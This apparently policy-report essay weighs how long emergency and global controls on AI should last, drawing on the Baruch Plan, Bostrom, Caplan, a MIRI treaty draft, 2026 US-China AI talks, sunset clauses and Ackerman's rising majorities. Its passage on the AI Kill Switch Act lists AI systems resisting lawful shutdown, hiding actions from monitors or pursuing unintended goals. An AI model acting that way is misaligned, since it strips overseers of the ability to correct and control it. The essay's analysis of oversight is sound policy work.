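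According to *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016), an intelligent attacker changes the defenders' behaviour only under two further conditions. The defenders must set up their defences first and in plain view, which exposes anyone who has none, and the attacker must be unable to commit to choosing a target at random.

Loss of control over AI has features of both games. One careless laboratory could cause a disaster, so everyone's safety depends partly on whoever makes the smallest effort. But research on how to control AI helps every country that reads it, which tempts governments to let others pay for it. Governments also can't easily tell how carefully a foreign company tests its models.

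The number of countries also matters. With the payoffs above, defending against the enemy is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will defend is above 75 percent. If each of the others is independently 95 percent likely to defend, the chance that all of them will is 77 percent with five others. With six it is 74 percent, and a cautious government should give up. An agreement among the few countries that can now build frontier models would therefore be easier to keep than one among dozens, and it would become harder to keep as the ability to build them spread.

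### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to put a dangerous technology under world control came within a year of Hiroshima. A committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, concluded in March 1946 that inspectors alone could not stop governments from diverting uranium to bombs. It wanted an international authority to own the mines, run the dangerous plants, and spread those plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and time to respond.

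On June 14 Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen to present the American proposal, took a revised version to the United Nations. He had added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet consent in the Security Council, and it never took effect.

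Each proposal would have left the side that made it safer than the other during the transition. Under the American proposal, Stalin would have had to open his country to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build them in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

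Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have worked. Some blame Baruch's insistence on removing the veto. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any system that kept him from getting the bomb, and the early start of his programme supports them. Either way, the danger to each government came from the other, not from a common outside threat such as an alien attack.

The plan had no end date, and because uranium can always fuel a bomb, the authority would have owned the world's supply permanently. The United States loosened its control of nuclear materials at home in 1954 and 1964, partly because companies wanted to use them. A world authority with a monopoly might have faced similar pressure, but it would have had to persuade many governments at once to change its charter.

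### Why great powers put their rivals first

The political scientist Nathan Sears examined this pattern in a 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. "Macrosecuritization" is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, in this case humanity. Sears argues that it depends on agreement among the great powers, which they seldom reach. Each government weighs warnings about human survival against warnings about national survival, and when the great powers are rivals, they usually put national survival first. His cases include the failure to control atomic energy.

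President Trump's reply to Dario Amodei in September 2026 fits this argument, because he answered a call for AI companies to slow down with a warning about China.

But great powers have cooperated against shared dangers. The Soviet Union and the United States both supported the eradication of smallpox, and in 1968 both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These agreements required little sacrifice from the leading powers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected their lead over everyone else. The 1972 ban on biological weapons required more, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years, helped by the lack of inspections.

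An agreement to slow AI would require greater sacrifices, since companies and governments expect large profits and military advantages from AI. An agreement between the United States and China to keep other countries from building superintelligence would be closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and therefore more likely.

### The argument for strong global control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for much stronger control in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from materials anyone can buy. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000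 people today.

His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity to stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- No authority can reliably stop states from harming one another or solve problems that need all of them to act.
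- People have many different motives, and a few would act destructively.

Inventions cannot be undone, and changing everyone's motives would be very hard, so Bostrom concentrates on policing and global governance. For a technology that any individual could misuse, he describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that continuously films and records them. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officials decide whether to intervene. He estimates that this might cost less than 1 percent of the world's output. He thinks the world would need effective global governance to control a technology that gives states an incentive to attack or race each other.

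Training a frontier model currently takes a huge data centre that inspectors could find, so controlling AI would not yet require anything like the panopticon. If better algorithms eventually let people train such models on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch far more people. Control would then expand because the danger had spread, even if no official was trying to hold on to power.

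### An authority with no rival

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), Bryan Caplan warns that a world government could be a worse danger than the ones it was meant to prevent. Totalitarian states have had to compete with freer countries. Their citizens and officials could see that people abroad lived better, and some escaped. Their leaders had to allow some reform or fall behind militarily. A totalitarian world government would have no rival states to create these pressures, so it might last for a very long time.

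Caplan put a 5 percent chance on a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He would lower this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 percent if only one remained. He makes clear that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much weight he gives to competition between states.

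Bostrom accepts much of this. He lists the abuse of surveillance by a despotic government among the risks of his proposal, and he acknowledges that strong global governance could become permanently oppressive. He concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to have the ability to build the panopticon, not that the world should build it now. He also warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. To reduce the risk, he proposes that several independent parties approve each use of the system and that each official see only the information he needs.

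This is a partial answer. Requiring several approvals helps only if the parties remain independent, and it is hard to see what would keep them independent in a world with one government. Caplan's argument is much weaker against a narrow authority in a world that still has separate states. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s and has shown no sign of turning into a world government. But the agency has no troops and relies on governments to punish violators, which is also why it could not prevent North Korea from getting the bomb. An AI authority strong enough to stop a great power would need more force than the agency has.

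### Who could end the control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size at which President Biden's order had required companies to report them. Anyone with more than a small number of advanced chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The coalition would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could still use existing models.

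The draft treaty is meant to last until AI development can continue without catastrophic risk, which inspectors could not measure the way they can count chips. An international technical body would gather evidence and could adjust the limits as the technology changed, but lifting the ban would in practice require the United States and China to agree that the danger had passed. A state could withdraw after giving notice, but the other parties would still be entitled to stop it from building superintelligence, by force as a last resort.

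Evidence that the danger has passed would be hard to obtain. Years without a disaster would be weak evidence, since they might only show that the controls were working. The most direct test of whether people can control a more powerful model is to build one, which the treaty forbids. Researchers would have to rely on theory and on experiments with smaller models, and the ban on dangerous research could cover some experiments that might settle the question. Supporters can reply that a mistaken decision to keep the treaty could be reversed later, unlike a mistaken decision to end it, but that argument would apply equally well after 50 years.

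The draft at least leaves two strong governments watching each other, which gives some protection against the danger Caplan describes. Other countries get less protection, because those two governments might find that the ban preserves their advantage and be in no hurry to end it.

Amodei's September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", has a title similar to that of a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

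Voluntary steps create less control than a treaty, so there is less to undo. The greater risk is that they would end too soon, because a company could leave once a competitor pulled ahead. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law unless the government approves, which would bring officials into the decision. Embedded evaluators could help end a slowdown at the right time, since they would see evidence that a company would otherwise judge alone. But they would need the right to publish that evidence and some independence from both the company and the government.

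### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI but have not agreed to limit it. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to begin new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In the Cairo Review's view, the subject came up mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos model. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for Washington and Beijing to alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The first session took place within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

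After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House called the technology "super intelligence". In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not commit to restricting the technology's development (世界新聞網, *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*).

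Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries would keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to humans. The agreement Bessent described covers many more operations than the 2024 one, but the evidence for it is one American official's description.

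The governments then confirmed November 27 as the date of the next session of the dialogue, United Daily News reported. In the middle of the month, they had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). They also need to decide what counts as an incident. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that drew on people close to the negotiations, recommended that they first define a major risk, then set deadlines for reporting one and consequences for failing to report.

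Even this modest arrangement could increase government control of AI companies at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can only warn the other about incidents it knows of. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is already considering such a rule, and the dialogue would give it another reason to recommend one.

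Rivalry limits how far the talks can go. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the limit of what US-China relations would allow. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

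The dialogue is also part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An incident channel could still last a long time if officials find it useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept it after the Soviet Union collapsed. It cost little and gave neither government power over anyone, so nobody had much reason to close it.

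## Rules meant to make emergency control end

Posner and Vermeule doubt that laws can restrain frightened people, but other legal scholars think emergency powers last largely because of how lawmakers write them. If a power continues until somebody ends it, its opponents have to organise a repeal, often against officials who hold secret evidence. If the power has an expiry date, its supporters have to organise a renewal instead.

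### Sunset clauses and routine renewal

A sunset clause is the simplest way to make those who want to keep an emergency law do the work of renewing it, because the law otherwise expires on a set date. Jacob Gersen's article "Temporary Legislation" (2007) defends such clauses mainly because they let legislators act quickly in a crisis and vote again when they know more.

An expiry date fails to end emergency powers when legislators renew them out of habit. In November 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in about a week. The powers were initially set to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them.

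In 2001 Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020. In 2003 Australia's Parliament gave its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, a power to detain people for questioning, with a three-year limit that Parliament later extended by ten years. "Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws" (Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, 2012) found that these time limits had prompted little serious reconsideration of the laws. Parliament abolished the detention power, which ASIO had never used, in 2020.

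American states have tried sunset clauses on ordinary agencies. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and about three dozen states soon had one. Many later repealed or suspended theirs because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system, which has a permanent commission with its own staff, and has abolished several dozen agencies. A deadline seems to achieve more when someone has the time and information to question a renewal.

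An expiry date achieves less when leaders put the renewal into a bill that has to pass. Congress extended the Defense Production Act in September 2026 through a stopgap funding law, so a member who opposed the extension would have had to vote against keeping the government open.

### Ending a power by vote

Legislators can also reserve the right to end a power whenever they choose. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress do this by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president cannot veto. The Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case in which the House of Representatives alone had voted to overrule immigration officials who let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

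In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Before *Chadha*, 51 senators and 218 representatives could end an emergency. Overriding a veto now takes 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes, so a president with the support of 34 senators can keep an emergency going.

In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds.

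Congress can get around *Chadha* by making emergencies expire by default. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, would end a new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The president could not use a veto to prolong the emergency, because Congress would not need to pass anything to end it.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed the best-known design after the September 11 attacks. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he accepted that governments might briefly detain people without the usual evidence to prevent a second attack, but he wanted to stop such powers from becoming normal. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the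 one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

At the last stage, 21 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman thought enough legislators already cared about civil liberties for this to work. An American Civil Liberties Union scorecard showed 115 representatives voting with the organization on at least 80 percent of the issues it tracked, and 88 could block an extension in the House. He also expected that a president would use his powers more carefully if he knew he would soon need the opposition's votes. The exact percentages mattered less to him, and he wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details".

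Rising thresholds give the executive more reason to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. In the United States, the opposition would be the party that does not hold the presidency. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would have a year to publish a report. He would also allow emergency powers only after an actual attack, because security services almost always report serious threats and outsiders cannot check those reports.

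South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. Parliament can extend an emergency by simple majority for up to three months, but each later extension needs 60 percent. Ackerman worried that one party might win that many seats alone. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the governing party held only 57.5 percent, so it would have needed other parties' votes to keep extending an emergency. The government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month. It lasted until April 2022. The government had a respectable reason for this choice, since the disaster law did not allow it to suspend constitutional rights. But the case shows that officials can avoid a strict rule by using a different power.

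In the United States, the rule itself would be easy to remove. Ackerman conceded that a constitutional amendment had no chance and suggested a statute instead, which a later Congress could repeal by the usual procedure, without an 80 percent vote.

### How much rising thresholds might shorten a power

The following example uses assumed probabilities. Suppose a power lasts one year at a time and every renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing. The average life of the power is then:

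1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 years

Now suppose rising thresholds cut the chance of renewal to 95 percent the first time, 80 percent the second, 60 percent the third and 40 percent every time after that. The average is the first year plus the chance of reaching each later one:

1 + 0.95 + (0.95 × 0.8) + (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6) + … = about 3.5 years

With Ackerman's two-month extensions instead of yearly ones, the same probabilities would give about seven months.

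The calculation assumes that each vote is independent and has known odds. But the same legislators vote each time, often for the same reasons, so a power that once wins 80 percent support will probably win it again. Suppose one power in five is so popular that it keeps a 95 percent chance of renewal at every threshold, perhaps because it burdens only foreigners. The overall average nearly doubles, and about 12 percent of all powers survive ten renewals, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the original calculation.

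A new crisis can also restart the process. Suppose that in some years a crisis resets the threshold to a simple majority, where renewal has a 95 percent chance, and the threshold then starts rising again.

| Assumption | Average life |
|---|---|
| Every renewal has a 95 percent chance | 20 years |
| Rising thresholds | 3.5 years |
| Rising thresholds, but one power in five always has a 95 percent chance | 6.8 years |
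| Rising thresholds, with a new crisis in one year out of ten | 3.8 years |
| Rising thresholds, with a new crisis in half of all years | 6.6 years |

Crises make little difference unless they are frequent, and AI produced several alarming incidents in 2026 alone. Ackerman's partial remedy would lower the threshold for declaring a new emergency only gradually after the last one expires, so a president could not let an emergency lapse and declare it again the next day by simple majority.

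### Courts and separate decision-makers

Judges can sometimes end a power that legislators have left in place. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided not to, which helped the steel companies' case.

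Courts tend to defer when they depend on the government for evidence. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the army's exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The exclusion had begun more than two years earlier, and the army had announced the day before the ruling that it would end. Government lawyers had not told the Court about intelligence reports that contradicted the army's claims.

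Export-control orders are especially hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the general law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. If Anthropic had sued over the June 2026 order, it would probably have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments.

Ackerman wanted judges to restrain the worst abuses but did not expect them to decide whether an emergency was real, because the situation would change before they finished. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected that detaining innocent people to reassure the public is wrong, and he had more faith in courts. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, also criticized Ackerman, rejecting the idea that a grave danger calls for setting the ordinary constitution aside.

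Another safeguard is to separate the body that declares an emergency from the one that uses the emergency powers. In the Roman Republic, the Senate asked a consul to name a dictator, who served for at most six months. This failed when Sulla and later Julius Caesar used their military power to take the office without the old time limit. Ackerman thought it would be odd for a modern country to replace an elected leader in the middle of a crisis, so he proposed letting the legislature decide whether the emergency powers continue.

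The June order separated these roles much less, since the Commerce Department identified the danger, issued the order and later lifted it. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, said such letters do not necessarily go through the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give licence applications. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) raises the concern that a few officials make these decisions and that the outcome may depend on who they are. For instance, Treasury Secretary Bessent reportedly handled Amazon's concerns about Mythos although he does not oversee AI testing.

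### Evidence from emergency constitutions

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have tested whether constitutional wording affects what governments do. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), they report that about nine in ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions.

Most governments seem to follow the rules, at least formally. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and identified 115, or about 13 percent, as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common in autocracies than in democracies, and after political turmoil than after natural disasters. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found signs that constitutions constrain even governments that took power in a military coup. These results suggest that emergency law has some value, though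 a government can easily obey a constitution that allows it almost anything.

Stricter rules may also lead some governments to break them. Among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely in countries with two-chamber parliaments. A second chamber can make approval harder to get, but these countries may also differ in other ways.

Critics of writing emergency powers into law often object that governments will use generous powers more readily. Bjørnskov and Voigt have found that governments declare more emergencies when the constitution makes declaring one easy. In related work, they studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily a government could declare an emergency and what powers it gained, such as suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. More people died in disasters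 where the executive stood to gain more power, even after the two economists adjusted for how many people each disaster affected.

They suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext for other aims. But the pattern did not differ significantly between governments that declared an emergency and those that didn't, so the deaths may have had another cause, such as weak institutions. None of these results show that a particular renewal rule shortens an emergency. They support keeping emergency powers narrow more than they support any one way of ending them.

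### What an emergency power over AI would need

The table applies these devices to three measures that governments have used or considered. The time limits are illustrations.

| | Order suspending a model | Pre-release review | Centralised project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A specific flaw or incident, which officials describe to the company in writing | A published level of dangerous capability | A law that names the danger |
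| End date | 14 days, unless a court upholds the order | 30 days for each model, and two years for the power to review | Two years, then rising majorities |
| Evidence for renewal | Tests showing that the flaw remains | Serious dangers that reviewers found and companies had missed | Safety results and intelligence on rivals, which opposition legislators can examine |
| Return of assets | Officials allow sales to resume and delete confidential data | Officials delete their copies of the model | Companies recover chips and staff on terms set in advance |
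| Publication | Reasons at once, and technical details after a repair | Every decision and delay | Yearly costs and staffing, and a full report within a year of closure |

Officials must be able to obtain the evidence for renewal while the control is working, because a year without incidents proves little. Tests can show whether a particular flaw still exists, and reviewers can count the problems they find. If they find nothing serious in 50 models, legislators have a reason to end the reviews or limit them to fewer models.

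Returning assets would be hardest after a centralised project. The government can hand back a data centre, but a company cannot be sure that officials have deleted every copy of its model's weights. Researchers from several companies might also have built a new model together using all the companies' secrets, and nobody could divide it among them. Congress would need to decide at the start who would own such a model. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for the "end-state" of a government project from the beginning, though she mainly means how the country would use its lead peacefully. The same plan could cover what happens to the laboratories.

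### Current orders and bills

In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that comes close to creating an emergency power over AI models. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

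Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) sets out several options for letting a government agency block dangerous models without giving it too much freedom. Under one option, the agency would have to ask a court for each remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act first, but its measures would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

| | Executive Order 14409 | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's framework |
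|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classified test threshold | An incident of a listed kind | A missing or poor evaluation, or one that finds a significant risk of catastrophe |
| End date | 30 days of early access for each model; none for the framework | None for a shutdown order | Bans on new models end when the company corrects the violation |
| Outside check | None specified | A federal appeals court, and a report to Congress | A court, possibly before the agency can act |
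| Publication | The government has kept its framework secret | Companies notify users of an order, but their reports to the government stay confidential | Companies and evaluators publish their findings |

The Kill Switch Act partly meets Ackerman's demand that an actual event be the trigger. But its list of triggers also includes a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which could cover many minor failures. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. Officials would face no penalty for leaving an order in place after the danger had passed, and no vote would be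 needed to renew it.

The bill would probably not have covered the flaw that worried officials in June, since nobody had reported a listed incident. Officials could still have used export controls. Because that older power has fewer conditions, it would let them avoid the new rules, much like South Africa's disaster law. A statute on suspending AI models would need to bar the government from using export controls or procurement law to get the same result.

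Anthropic's framework limits officials more tightly. The agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of a danger. This would make political favouritism harder, but it could leave the agency unable to act if it had secret intelligence about a threat that outside evaluators had missed. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the government's discretion, although it also proposes letting officials stop its products. OpenAI's plan is weaker in this respect because its evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

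The White House accord of September 2026 leaves most of these questions open. The Cato Institute praises its flexibility but complains that the accord lists what companies must do and not when, how or with what tools the government may intervene. The institute asks whether a company that breaks the accord might face an export-control order like the one against Anthropic.

### When an end date removes a safeguard

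An end date can arrive while the danger is still there. Poland's constitution limits a state of emergency to 90 days, with one extension of 60. Ackerman thinks a fixed limit like this invites lawlessness, because a government still facing a real threat might ignore it. Under his rising thresholds, a very large majority can continue an emergency for as long as it wants.

But these voting rules also let a small minority end emergency control. At the 80 percent stage, 21 senators could remove a control on a model that helps people make biological weapons, perhaps to win a concession on something else. As with Section 702, legislators may let a power lapse for reasons unrelated to the danger.

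Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a danger remains, and that ending the control would then cause 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from ending it is 50 units, so it makes sense to keep a control that does 20 units of harm. If the possible harm is human extinction, however, even a tiny chance that the danger remains is enough to justify the control, so this reasoning would justify keeping it forever.

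Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by making some measures permanent and letting others expire. Rules on testing, reporting incidents and protecting model weights could be ordinary permanent laws that apply to every large developer and can be reviewed by courts. Powers to suspend one company's product, classify its research or merge it with its competitors could expire unless legislators renewed them. Orders already in force could continue for a fixed period after the power lapsed, as they did under Section 702, so that a stalled vote would not remove every protection overnight.

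Some measures would be hard to classify as either temporary emergency controls or permanent safeguards. People who fear catastrophe see a ban on releasing a model that fails a safety test as a basic safeguard, but people who fear the ratchet would take a permanent ban as confirmation that emergency control never ends.
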